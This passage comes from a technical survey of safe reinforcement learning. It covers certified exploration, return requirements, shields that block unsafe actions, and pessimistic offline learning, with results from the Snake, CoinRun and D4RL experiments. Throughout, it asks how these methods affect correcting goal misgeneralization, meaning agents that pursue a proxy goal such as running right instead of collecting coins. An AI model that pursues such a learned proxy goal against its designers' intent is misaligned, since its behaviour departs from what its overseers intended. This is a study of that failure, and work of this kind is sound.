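When GoSafe finds a new safe region in the third stage, it returns to the earlier stages to explore it.

Baumann and colleagues used GoSafe to tune two controller settings for a Furuta pendulum, a pole that a rotating arm has to keep balanced. After 20 rounds of ordinary SafeOpt and 100 rounds of learning about backups, the algorithm began to try uncertified settings. It had to interrupt most of these trials, but it eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better controller, and the pole never dropped. A rival method that discourages unsafe trials without forbidding them reached a similar result after 28 rounds in one run and 18 in another, but it failed 10 times in the first run and 7 times in the second.

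GoSafe is guaranteed to find the best setting only if the robot, while using that setting, never touches the edge of the region that the backups cover. If the robot touches the edge, a backup ends the trial early. In the pendulum experiments, Baumann and colleagues gave such trials a reward of 0, whatever the setting would have earned. If a backup interrupted an agent with a proxy goal during a detour that led to the intended goal, recording a reward of 0 would count against the detour.

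### The requirement to return

An agent that moves through an environment faces a further danger, which is that it may get stuck. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, observed that most exploration algorithms assume the agent can always get back from wherever it goes. This is false for a helicopter that may crash or a rover that may slide into a crater. They therefore define safety as the ability to return. If someone recalled the agent at a random time T, it would have to be able to get home with at least a chosen probability δ:

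P(agent returns home from its position at time T) ≥ δ.

The agent must also know how to return. If the way back is either left or right and the agent cannot tell which, the move counts as risky even though a way back certainly exists. Deciding whether any policy meets this requirement is NP-hard, meaning no efficient general method is known, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly.

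One of their experiments shows how the requirement can limit what an agent learns. The agent explores a grid in which each square has a height from 1 to 5. It can drop down any cliff but can climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of the squares next to it. In one layout, the squares to the east would reveal much more of the map than the others. Going east is safe with probability 0.8, because only one of the five possible heights of an unseen square would block the way back. The agent never went east when δ was 1.0. It did when δ was lower, but δ had to be well below 0.8 because the stricter condition doubled the estimated risk in this case from 0.2 to 0.4.

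No safety at all was worse, however. Moldovan and Abbeel also simulated a rover for 15,000 steps on a map of a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars and measured how much it reduced its uncertainty about the terrain:

| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy of the terrain model) |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| None | 3,214 |

The rover without a safety requirement soon got stuck in a crater and learned the least. Among the three safety levels, the rover learned more when it was allowed to take more risk. When mistakes end exploration, some caution can therefore help an agent collect more evidence, but too much can reduce what it collects.

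The return requirement also rules out some harmless moves. Suppose a displaced CoinRun coin lies at the bottom of a lava-free pit too deep for the agent to jump out of. Dropping in would do no harm and would give the agent the evidence it needs, but a strict return requirement would forbid it.

### How the safety threshold changes which goals an agent reaches

Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues measured the trade-off between caution and reach. In their experiments, a "goal" is a position the designers tell the agent to reach, not something the agent has inferred from its reward. They first train a safety policy in simulation. A second policy then learns to reach the goals, and a switch selects which policy acts at each step. The switch estimates how many steps the safety policy would need to return the system to a calm state, averaging over the worst 10% of predicted outcomes.

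One task was a version of CartPole, in which the agent moves a cart along a track to keep a pole upright. The agent fails if the cart leaves the track or the pole tilts too far. The experimenters varied the threshold number of steps at which the safety policy takes over and the threshold at which it hands control back.

| Safety policy takes over above | Hands back control below | Failures | Goals reached |
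|---|---|---|---|
| 30 steps | 30 steps | None in any run | Very few |
| 70 steps | 30 steps | At most 27 per run, none in some | About 70% |
| 70 steps | 70 steps | Very many | More than with 30 and 30 |

A standard method with no protection reached about 98% of the goals. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues attribute the gap to some goals being close to the ends of the track, where the safety policy kept the cart from going. A safety threshold therefore removes experience unevenly. If a proxy goal and the intended goal differed only at positions near the ends, the agent would lose experience of those positions first.

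The effect depends on the task. With a simulated drone, the protected agent failed at most 7 times in a run and reached nearly as many goals on average as the unprotected one, although its results varied more between runs. On the cart, all the failures at the middle setting happened while the safety policy was in control, because the switch came too late. A better safety policy might therefore allow looser thresholds.

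### What "optimal" means under a safety rule

Papers on safe exploration often prove that their algorithm finds an optimal or nearly optimal policy, where "optimal" means the best of the permitted policies. Bottero and colleagues compare their algorithm's result with the best setting in the largest reachable safe set, while Wendl and colleagues compare theirs with the best policy that respects the cost limit.

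The algorithm that Murali and colleagues propose, CoLSafe-MDP, has a guarantee of the same sort. It explores a grid in which the agent knows how its moves work but not which cells are safe or rewarding. A cell joins the certified space only if the agent can enter it from cells that are already certified and can get back. Murali and colleagues prove that, after a finite exploration phase and with high probability, the agent's policy satisfies

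V(agent) ≥ V* − 2b/(1 − γ),

where V is the expected discounted reward, b is the accuracy the designers ask for in the estimates, and V* is the value of the best policy "restricted to the safe space".

A policy that pursues a proxy goal can fully meet a guarantee like this. If the safety rule in the earlier example with 1,000 CoinRun levels barred all 20 off-route coins instead of 15, the best permitted policy would average 9.8. Running right earns the same average, so an agent that ran right would have zero regret. The proof would be correct, but the agent would still run past the first displaced coin it met after the designers lifted the rule.

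A cost limit does not expose the mistake either. Wendl and colleagues argue that keeping reward and cost separate stops an agent from earning high reward through harmful behaviour. This holds for harms the designers included in the cost. If the cost counts collisions, for example, running past a coin adds nothing to it.

### What the agent explores for

Safe exploration algorithms look mostly for information about safety. In its first phase, CoLSafe-MDP picks out the certified cells that border possibly safe ones and sends the agent to the one whose safety is most uncertain. The agent records rewards on the way, but they do not affect where it goes. The phase ends when the safety estimate for every certified cell is accurate enough.

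In a test on a 40-by-40 map of Martian terrain, the algorithm finished this phase in 0.79 seconds with no violations, while an older method took 10.73 seconds and committed one. Murali and colleagues also report that the algorithm certified 1,979 states as safe, compared with 674 for the older method. The map has only 1,600 cells, so 1,979 cannot be a count of them, and the claim that the algorithm finds nearly three times as many safe states is doubtful.

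SOOPER gives the explorer a bonus proportional to σ(s, a), the uncertainty of its model, both to find better behaviour and to enlarge the set of policies it can certify, so it has no separate phase for safety. In the version that Wendl and colleagues analyse mathematically, σ measures uncertainty about how the environment responds to actions, and the reward function is assumed to be known. The agent therefore gets no bonus for visiting a displaced coin on a stretch of floor where it can already predict its own movements perfectly, even if it has never found out what touching the coin is worth.

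Some of these algorithms check for overlooked rewards within the certified area. In its second phase, CoLSafe-MDP assumes that each uncertain cell is as rewarding as the data allow, so the agent goes to check it. An agent that explored CoinRun this way would probably touch any displaced coin it was allowed to reach. It would not seek out a coin outside the certified area, because the algorithm plans only over certified cells.

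### When a growing safe set is enough

Defenders of certified exploration can reply that safe sets grow as the agent learns, so a distinguishing situation that is out of bounds now may be certified later. Wendl and colleagues designed their algorithm to expand the safe set for a related reason. The best policy may lie outside the set that the algorithm can certify at first, and an agent that searched only within that set would never find it.

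Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) found in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* that how far a safe set grows depends heavily on what the designers know at the start. Their feasible zone is a set of states and actions from which the agent can stay safe forever under every outcome it cannot yet rule out. Their method, SEE, computes the largest such zone, lets the agent explore all of it, uses the data to rule out more outcomes, and recomputes the zone. The zone never shrinks, and the process stops when neither the zone nor the model can improve further.

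Yang and colleagues prove that the safe zone can grow only if data from inside it also provide information about what lies outside. They therefore assume a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how sharply the outcome can change between similar states and actions. The method may certify something dangerous if L is too low, but each observation provides little information about nearby states and actions if L is too high.

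They tested this on a simple simulated system with a position, a velocity and five possible actions. Its true Lipschitz constant is 1.73. They varied L and the size of the region around the resting point in which the agent knew the dynamics exactly from the start:

| Radius of the known region (states, actions) | Assumed L | Share of the largest possible zone that SEE reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1.73 | 0.04% |
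| 1, 1 | 1.73 | 0.44% |
| 2, 1 | 1.73 | 100% |
| 2, 1 | 1.90 | 100% |
| 2, 1 | 2.00 | 1.08% |
| 2, 1 | 2.50 | 0.84% |

An estimate of L about 10% too high still let the zone grow to its full size, but one about 16% too high stopped it at 1%. On a simulated pendulum, the zone stopped growing after 14 rounds, before it reached the largest possible size. Yang and colleagues could not tell whether a shortcut in their calculation caused this or whether no safe method could have reached the rest. They also expect that when the full zone consists of separate parts, exploration will usually fill only the part where it began, as SafeOpt did.

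Growth of the safe region can therefore bring an agent to a distinguishing situation if three conditions hold. The situation must satisfy the safety rule, because more learning will not certify a ledge that really is too dangerous. A chain of safe steps must lead to it from the starting set, or the agent must have a backup that can rescue it on the way, as in GoSafe. The designers' assumptions must also be accurate enough for the agent to certify each step from the one before. A displaced coin at the far end of a safe but unfamiliar corridor could meet all three conditions. A coin on a safe platform surrounded by lava would fail the second unless a backup could help.

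Certification only permits the agent to go there, and the agent must still touch the coin often enough to change its policy. Timing may make this harder, because a safe set expands outwards from familiar states. By the time it includes the displaced coins, the agent may have spent most of its training running right for full reward. Agents in Brown and Young's mazes kept the preference they had learned first, which suggests that the delay could matter, although those agents never lost reward by keeping that preference. Where possible, designers could include a few distinguishing situations in the starting safe set, so that the agent meets them before its habits settle.

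## Shields that block unsafe actions

A shield blocks an agent's dangerous actions before they reach the environment, and the agent otherwise learns as usual. The shield's designers supply a safety rule and a model of the environment, and a computer works out from these which actions are dangerous. Algorithms such as SafeOpt instead have to find out which settings are safe as they go.

### Building a shield

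Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, brought shields into reinforcement learning. One of their examples is a controller for a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes the inflow valve and has to learn by trial how to use little energy. They build its shield in four steps:

1. The designers write the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold at every moment. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.
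2. They describe the environment in a simplified model that contains only what matters to the rule. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out.
3. A program treats the rule and the model as a game in which the environment does the worst that the model allows. It finds all the states from which the agent can keep to the rule forever.
4. In each of these states, the shield permits only the actions that are certain to lead to another of them.

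The finished shield never lets the valve open when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the valve would have to stay open for three seconds and up to 6 litres could flow in during that time. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield of this kind prevents every violation as long as the model is right. They also prove that it blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, the agent could no longer be sure of keeping to the rule. The calculation does not include reward or energy use.

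Where outcomes are partly random, certainty is often too much to ask, and designers set a limit on risk instead. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of action a in state s as

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · p(s′).

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching s′, and p(s′) is the probability of a later violation if the agent acts as safely as it can from there on. An action counts as safe if its risk is no higher than a threshold δ.

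A shield can sit before the agent or after it. A pre-shield sits before the agent and offers it only the safe actions:

allowed(s) = {a : risk(s, a) ≤ δ}.

If no action meets the threshold, it offers the least risky ones. An agent that estimates the long-run return Q(s, a) of each action then follows the shielded policy

π_shield(s) = the action in allowed(s) with the highest Q(s, a).

A post-shield sits between the agent and the environment. It checks the action π(s) that the agent has chosen and replaces it if necessary:

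π_shield(s) = π(s) if risk(s, π(s)) ≤ δ, and f(s, π(s)) otherwise,

where f is a rule for picking a safe substitute, such as braking.

An agent with a pre-shield never finds out what a blocked action would have earned. With a post-shield, the learning algorithm may still record a result for the action the agent chose, although the environment never carried it out. Suppose a CoinRun agent tries to jump for a coin on a ledge above lava, and the post-shield makes it step to the right instead. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two ways to score the jump, neither of which uses the reward for touching the coin. The algorithm can record a penalty, which then counts as evidence against going for displaced coins, or it can credit the jump with whatever the step to the right earned, which makes the two actions look equally good.

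They write that with the second method the agent "never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions", because the shield always turns them into safe ones. The first method doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids unsafe actions either. They conclude that the shield has to stay on after training with both methods.

### What shielded agents learned in Snake

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) measured what happens when the shield does not stay on. In their two-player version of the video game Snake, each player steers a snake through a network of corridors and wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by cutting off the other snake. At every crossing, the shield calculates how likely each corridor is to lead to a collision within the next few steps.

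The agent received 10 for each apple, 100 for a win, −100 for a loss and −50 for a tie. Könighofer and colleagues chose these rewards to encourage reckless play, since a snake has to come close to its opponent to cut it off. They trained agents for 270,000 steps with deep Q-learning, a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network, in four ways:

- without a shield;
- behind a strict shield, which blocks any action with a collision risk above 1%;
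- behind the same strict shield, with a penalty of −100 for every blocked action;
- behind a permissive shield, which blocks only actions with a risk above 50%, with the same penalty.

Each trained agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 games behind the strict one.

| Training | Wins without a shield | Average reward | Wins with the shield | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
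| No shield | 870 | 78.13 | 913 | 95.97 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 39.06 | 906 | 93.26 |
| Strict shield, penalties | 776 | 60.28 | 919 | 97.50 |
| Permissive shield, penalties | 741 | 45.05 | 925 | 96.89 |

During training, all three shielded agents collected more reward than the unshielded one. But when all four played without a shield, the agent that had trained without one won most often.

Könighofer and colleagues do not state how many times they repeated the training, and the figures appear to describe one trained agent per method. Over a thousand games, the gap between 870 and 698 wins is too large for luck in play to explain, but luck in training could explain it, because a second run of the same method might have produced a better or worse agent. Luck in play could explain the small gap between the two penalised agents and the differences between all four agents with the shield on.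 The main pattern appeared again in another experiment, with a different map and rewards that favoured eating apples over attacking, where the agent trained without a shield also did better and collided less once the shield was off.

The shielded agent did not learn to avoid collisions because it had almost no collisions to learn from. When an unshielded agent crashes, it receives −100 and lowers its estimate for the move that led there. The strict shield blocks nearly all such moves, so the network can estimate their value only from what it has learned about other moves, and it can rate a fatal turn as highly as a harmless one. The shielded agents also specialised in cutting off the other snake instead of collecting apples, a strategy that works well as long as the shield prevents crashes.

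In terms of the four conditions for correcting a goal, the agent did encounter the dangerous situations in training, but it could not take the action that would have revealed how harmful they were.

### Why penalties helped only in part

A penalty for each blocked action is meant to teach the agent what it would otherwise learn from crashing. With the strict shield, the penalty raised the number of unprotected wins from 698 to 776, less than half of the way to 870. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty comes too early. The shield blocks moves that could lead to a collision several steps later, so the agent receives −100 for choosing to turn into a corridor and never for the crash itself. This may make it harder for the network to learn what the danger is.

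The size of the penalty may add to the problem. A blocked action receives the same penalty as losing the game, even if its risk of collision is barely above 1%. The agent therefore learns which actions the shield blocks, which is only a rough guide to their consequences. This mismatch matters more for a proxy goal. If a shield penalised every attempt to reach a coin above lava, the agent would learn to stay away from the ledge but nothing about the value of the coin.

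Könighofer and colleagues did not set out to test goal misgeneralization, but their Snake results resemble it. The reward was correct, training left out the situations in which the reward would have mattered, and the agent behaved badly when those situations appeared. But the agent still tried to win, and won about 70% of its games, and nothing suggests that it had adopted a different goal. A simpler explanation is that it did not know which moves were dangerous. A direct test would use a shield to keep an agent away from CoinRun's displaced coins during training, then remove the shield and see whether the agent goes for the coins or the right-hand wall.

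### Removing a shield gradually

An agent can get the real reward for a blocked action if the shield sometimes lets it through. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) tests this on six small grid tasks in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings. In one task it must cross a maze of traps, and in another it must reach an exit before a faster robot catches it. The researchers trained the agents for 5,000 episodes with REINFORCE, a simple on-policy algorithm. After 1,000 episodes, they switched the shield off suddenly in some runs, and in others they applied it with a probability that they lowered step by step from 1 to 0.

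| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

The figures are averages over the six tasks, and an episode can contain at most one violation. The shield allows none while it is on, so the 1,867 violations after a sudden switch-off must have occurred in about 47% of the remaining 4,000 episodes. Agents that never had a shield broke the rule in 63% of their episodes. The agents had therefore learned little about avoiding danger from a thousand episodes with the shield, as in Snake.

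Gradual removal worked much better. Carr and colleagues do not report how quickly p fell, so the shield may have prevented many of the violations during training. The five violations after training are better evidence that the agents had learned the rule. Unlike a penalised agent in Snake, an agent behind a fading shield sometimes takes the forbidden action and gets the environment's own reward for it. The same method would occasionally let a CoinRun agent touch a coin that the shield had barred.

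It might need more such visits than the table suggests. In the maze task, the agent loses 1,000 points when it hits a trap, so a single accident changes the policy a great deal, but a displaced coin is worth no more than the coins the agent already collects by running right. The method also allows some real accidents. Carr and colleagues recommend it for shields that are stricter than they need to be, where breaking the rule is unfortunate but not critical.

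### Introducing a shield late

Other researchers have left the shield off at the start. In *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, He, León and Belardinelli (2021) did this because their shield relies on a model of the environment that the agent learns from its own experience, not one supplied by the designers, and at first that model is poor. If it labels every state as unsafe, the shield keeps the agent from exploring, and the agent never gathers the data that would correct the labels. A wrong safety judgement can therefore prevent its own correction, just as a wrong goal can.

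In a grid world with forbidden squares, He and colleagues left the shield off for the first 10 episodes. They then used it in every third episode, in every second episode after the first 20, and in every episode after the first 30. Across five trained agents, this schedule consistently led to more reward during the first 100 episodes than shielding from the start. The complete method also reduced accidents. On a fixed map, its agents entered forbidden squares 1,262 times during training and 0.30 times per test episode, compared with 2,306 and 2.25 times for unshielded agents.

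He and colleagues also trained agents behind a shield that looks ahead in the simulator itself. This shield therefore made no mistakes in this grid world, and its agents never entered a forbidden square. The agents with the learned shield appeared to be best at predicting the next ten frames of the game. The researchers suggest one possible reason, which is that an agent that has never been in an unsafe state may have trouble representing one.

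Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, also build the shield from the agent's own data. During training, the shield treats actions it has no data on as harmless and permits them. Only the final shield treats such actions as violations. Tappler and colleagues explain that doing so earlier would prohibit exploration.

This is a useful compromise for an agent with a proxy goal. The training shield blocks places that have proved dangerous and leaves unfamiliar ones open, so the agent can still reach a displaced coin in an unexplored but safe corner. But the agent has to fall into some pits before the shield can block them. Tappler and colleagues tested the method on 24 slippery grid worlds and repeated each experiment 30 times. On several of the larger maps, shielded agents learned to reach the goal sooner, in one case after about half as many episodes.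 The shield made little difference on maps where the best path lay further from the pits.

### The case for leaving the shield on

Defenders of shields can answer that the problem in Snake arises only if someone removes the shield. With the shield on, each of the four agents won between 906 and 925 games. Alshiekh and colleagues never intended their shields to be temporary, and Könighofer and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on while the agent is in use.

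A permanent shield has clear advantages. Pranger and Könighofer built TempestPy, a library that adds a shield to a standard training program in a few lines of code. They tested it on a grid where the agent may slip into lava and on another where an adversary patrols, and averaged the results over five runs. On the lava grid, the shielded agents earned high rewards early and had few accidents, while the unshielded agents reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava. On the grid with the adversary, the unshielded agents never learned to evade it.

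A shield can even increase the evidence an agent collects, as the return requirement did for the simulated Mars rover. In the maze task of Carr and colleagues, an agent moving at random without a shield crashed after about 12 steps. With a shield, it lasted about 47 steps on average and reached the exit. A shielded agent would be more likely to find a displaced coin if the coin lay on safe ground beyond a row of traps.

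There is also a proof that a shield need not make the final policy worse. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, study safety filters, which do the work of a post-shield and are common in robotics. They call a filter perfect if it replaces every action that could take the agent out of the largest region in which it can stay safe forever, and leaves all other actions alone. To the agent, the filter is simply part of the environment. Suppose it learns a policy whose return in this filtered environment is within ε of the best possible. Oh and colleagues prove that if the same filter runs in deployment, then

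V(policy with filter) ≥ V*(safe) − ε,

where V is the expected discounted return and V*(safe) is the return of the best policy that never fails. The agent therefore loses nothing by learning behind the filter, compared with the best that any safe agent could do. In their experiments on a standard set of simulated robot tasks, filtered agents committed no violations in training and ended up at least as good as unfiltered ones.

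Among filters that guarantee safety, a perfect one also removes the least corrective evidence, because it never keeps the agent out of a situation it could survive. Real shields are usually stricter. In one of Carr and colleagues' tasks, a rover has to reach a far corner without running out of fuel, and its shield sends it back to recharge whenever there is any chance of being stranded. When episodes were very short, the shielded rover never reached its target, while an unshielded one often got there in under 13 steps by taking the risk.

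Perfect filters are hard to build for complicated machines. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to act as the filter. They note that the proof does not carry over to the network, because it only approximates a perfect filter. With this filter, a simulated humanoid robot with 29 degrees of freedom still reached a safety rate of 99.95% on a task that required walking while keeping clear of a protected area, and it kept 97% of the return it earned without the filter.

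### What a permanent shield has to cover

As with the guarantees for certified exploration, an agent that runs to the right can fully meet the guarantee of Oh and colleagues if the shield stops it from reaching any displaced coin. Leaving the shield on makes this harmless only while the environment and its rewards stay the same, as the proof assumes. If new levels contain displaced coins on safe ground, the agent will run past them, and the shield will not block it because doing so breaks no safety rule.

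When an agent has learned a wrong goal, a shield protects only against the harms that its rule describes. Alshiekh and colleagues shielded an agent in Seaquest, a video game in which a submarine rescues divers and dodges or destroys other objects. The rule required the submarine to surface before its oxygen ran out and forbade it to surface too early without a diver. The agent never broke this rule, but the shield did nothing to prevent collisions with other objects because the rule did not cover them. Designers of a permanent shield have to foresee every serious harm that the agent's goal could lead to, which is particularly hard if they do not know which goal it has learned.

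The model must also hold in deployment, though it need not be very detailed. Carr and colleagues prove that a shield against bad states works even if all the model's probabilities are wrong, provided that the model includes every transition that can really happen. But a single missing transition can make the shield useless. If water flowed into Alshiekh and colleagues' tank at 3 litres per second, which their model rules out, the shield would permit every action from then on, because their construction counts any departure from the model as a win for the agent. The new situations that reveal a proxy goal are also the ones a model is most likely to have missed.

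Pranger and Könighofer's tool has to list every state of the model, which limits it to small problems. Users also have to write the model themselves for anything outside the pair's own grid worlds. A learned filter like that of Zhang and colleagues avoids both limits but lacks the guarantee.

How well an agent performs when its shield fails depends on what it has learned without the shield's help. The Snake results suggest that in a simulator, where training accidents harm nobody, designers can prepare for such failures by training the agent without a shield and adding one for deployment. The agent trained without a shield won 913 games with one, about as many as the other agents, and still won 870 with the shield off. On a real machine, training without a shield would cause the accidents that the shield is meant to prevent.

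## Pessimistic learning from recorded data

In offline learning, an agent can avoid the dangers of trial and error because it learns from a fixed set of recorded data and cannot test anything until training is over. Each record contains a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The records might come from human drivers, hospital files or an older controller.

An agent that learns offline depends on others to gather the evidence that would correct a wrongly learned goal. A CoinRun agent could learn the value of a coin above lava from a recording of a skilled player jumping for it, but without such a recording it has no way to learn this.

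### Why missing actions look too good

Q-learning moves each value estimate towards a target that includes the estimate for the highest-rated action in the next state. In offline learning, the dataset may not contain that action, so its estimate is only a guess. Some guesses are too high, and choosing the highest estimate tends to select them. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that an online agent would correct such an error by trying the action and observing the reward. An offline agent can't do this, so its overestimates persist.

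Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, show why overestimates do more harm here than underestimates. Let f(x) be the true return of policy x and g(x) the return that the algorithm estimates from the data. The algorithm chooses the policy with the highest g. Its regret, the shortfall from the best policy x*, is at most

min over x of [(f(x*) − f(x)) + (f(x) − g(x))] + max over x of [g(x) − f(x)].

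The "min" part is small if there is at least one good policy that the algorithm does not badly underestimate, but the "max" part is small only if it does not badly overestimate any policy. Buckman and colleagues argue that avoiding every bad overestimate is very hard, because there are far more possible policies than data, and most of them are bad. An algorithm that takes its estimates at face value will probably choose a bad policy that it overrates.

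Pessimistic methods lower the estimated value of actions that the data cover poorly. As a result, they underrate some good policies but are much less likely to choose a disastrous one.

### A penalty that shrinks with the count

The most direct method subtracts a penalty that depends on how often the dataset contains an action. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an algorithm of this kind by Jin, Yang and Wang, pessimistic value iteration (PEVI). With a common choice of penalty, its estimate is

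Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − β / √n(s, a),

where r(s, a) is the average recorded reward, V(s′) is the average estimated value of the next states in the data, n(s, a) is how often action a occurs in state s, and β sets the degree of pessimism. An action that never occurs gets the lowest possible value. This is the reverse of the bonus that Rashid and colleagues add for rarely tried actions.

Suppose option A averages 0.8 over 100 recorded trials, option B averages 1 over 4 trials, and β is 1. A scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 and B scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the agent chooses A although B is better. If B had the same average over 12 trials, it would score 0.71 and the agent would choose it. As *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges, the agent avoids regions that the data covers poorly, even if their true value is high.

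Another family of methods penalises a policy for differing from the one that collected the data. Buckman and colleagues find that this is a cruder form of pessimism. A count penalty on a good action becomes negligible with enough data on that action, but a penalty for differing from the recorded policy stays the same however much data there is, so the agent may never reach the best policy. This matters for correcting a goal when, for example, the recorded players seldom left their route for a coin. As the dataset grows, their few detours add up and the count penalty on detours fades, while the penalty for departing from the players' habits remains.

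### Conservative Q-learning

Counting works poorly when states are camera images, because the same image hardly ever occurs twice. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the method of Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, needs no counts. It adds a term to the usual training loss, which in its best-known version becomes

α · mean[log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_data)] + ½ · mean[(Q(s, a_data) − target)²].

The sum runs over all actions in a recorded state, a_data is the recorded action, and α sets the strength of the extra term. The logarithm is close to the highest estimate in the state, so minimising it lowers the estimates of whichever actions look best. Subtracting Q(s, a_data) pushes the estimates of recorded actions back up. The estimate therefore falls for an action that looks good but never occurs in the data.

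Kumar, Zhou and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, the estimated value of the agent's policy is no higher than its true value. The guarantee covers the policy as a whole, so the algorithm may still overestimate the value of individual actions. In their experiments, CQL often reached two to five times the return of earlier methods.

A simplified case shows how CQL treats rare actions. If the algorithm keeps a separate estimate for every state and action, and pushes down each action in proportion to how often the current policy takes it, every update sets

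Q(s, a) = target − α · (π(a | s) / π_data(a | s) − 1),

where π is the policy's probability of taking the action and π_data is the action's share of the records in that state. Suppose that recorded players left their route for a coin in 1% of cases and that the policy would do so in 50%. The update then lowers the estimate for the detour by 49α. With α at 0.1, this is 4.9, and a coin worth 10 remains attractive. With α at 1, the estimate falls far below zero. The reduction depends on the detour's share of the data, so a larger dataset with the same share would not help unless the designers also lowered α. They can do this safely, since the α that the guarantee requires falls as data accumulate.

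### Learning from the wrong reward

Pessimism can influence an agent so strongly that the reward hardly matters. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in standard offline datasets with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negatives of the true rewards. They then trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. Two of these, ATAC and PSPI, are provably pessimistic. The others were CQL, implicit Q-learning (IQL) and the decision transformer, which predicts actions from past sequences.

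The benchmarks included 15 datasets of simulated walking and running robots from a collection called D4RL, and 15 tasks for a robot arm from another called Meta-World. In the hopper task from D4RL, a one-legged robot has to move forward as fast as possible without falling. A score of 0 corresponds roughly to random actions and 100 to an expert. ATAC achieved these average scores over ten training runs:

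| Source of the data | Score of the data | True reward | True reward, falls removed | Zero reward | Random reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained agent | 1.2 | 5.6 | 18.8 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Partly trained agent | 44.3 | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Partly trained agent's whole training history | 15.0 | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Partly trained agent and expert | 64.8 | 104.2 | 98.9 | 106.4 | 92.2 | 90.4 |
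| Expert | 108.5 | 111.1 | 111.4 | 110.9 | 110.7 | 110.9 |

When trained with any of the wrong rewards on data from the partly trained agent, ATAC scored above 90, about twice that agent's score. This was true even of the negated reward, which should have taught the robot to fall over or move backwards.

The "falls removed" column makes the comparison fair, because when Li and colleagues used wrong rewards, they also deleted the records of the moments when the robot fell. On the untrained agent's data, this deletion alone raised the score with the true reward from 5.6 to 18.8, so it explains much of the apparent advantage of wrong rewards there. It also explains why CQL scored only 0.7 with a zero reward on expert data, compared with 101.2 with the true reward. Once the falls were removed, CQL scored 0.6 even with the true reward.

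The experimenters also chose the degree of pessimism separately for each dataset and reward, picking the setting that scored best on the real task. The agents therefore benefited indirectly from the true reward, and someone without access to it could not tune them this way.

On the robot-arm tasks, ATAC and PSPI with wrong rewards generally matched or beat an agent that only imitated the data. In a task of inserting a peg from the side, the imitator succeeded 58% of the time, ATAC with the true reward 82%, and ATAC with the negated reward 92%. Li and colleagues had changed the benchmark so that its datasets marked success as the end of an episode. They state that these results would generally not appear in the original version, where successes and failures last equally long.

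### Why staying alive was enough

Li and colleagues attribute the results to two causes that work together. A pessimistic agent tends to stay among the states and actions in its dataset (the data support), which they call its survival instinct. In these datasets, staying within the support also happened to mean doing the task well.

A small grid world with lava shows how this works. The agent starts in a corner and has 20 steps to reach a key, where it can stay. The true reward is 1 for the key, −1 for lava and −0.01 for any other move. The dataset contains 100 identical episodes that take the best path to the key and 400 identical ones that run into lava, at which point the recording stops.

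An imitator copies the most common behaviour, so it walks into the lava and gets an average return of −1.19. PEVI reaches the key and gets 0.92, the best possible return, whether it is given the true reward or any of the three wrong ones.

The zero reward is the easiest case to follow. PEVI works backwards from the end of the episode. An episode that reaches the key continues to the last step, so its final value is 0. An episode that ends in lava stops early, so the dataset has no data for the remaining steps, and PEVI gives them its lowest value, −1 or less. PEVI therefore ranks the path to the key higher, even though every reward in the data is 0.

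The hopper data have the same feature. Recording stopped when the robot fell, so longer episodes had higher scores. The partly trained agent lasted 457 steps on average before it fell. The agent that ATAC trained with the zero reward lasted almost the full 1,000 steps.

### How pessimism becomes a constraint

The proof shows that a pessimistic algorithm solves a constrained Markov decision process, the kind of problem in which a cost must stay under a limit, although nobody has specified a cost. Its main idea takes four steps:

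1. Define a cost c(s, a) that is 1 if the pair of state s and action a lies outside the data support and 0 if it lies inside.
2. Take the reward in the dataset, r, which may be wrong, and form a new reward r − λc, with a large λ. The two rewards are identical on every recorded pair, so no dataset could tell them apart.
3. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm has to do well under every reward that fits the data, including very low rewards outside the support. It must therefore do well under r − λc.
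4. This reward is the Lagrangian of a constrained problem, with λ as the price of leaving the data. A policy that does well under it nearly solves

maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ 0,

where V_r and V_c are the policy's expected discounted totals of reward and cost.

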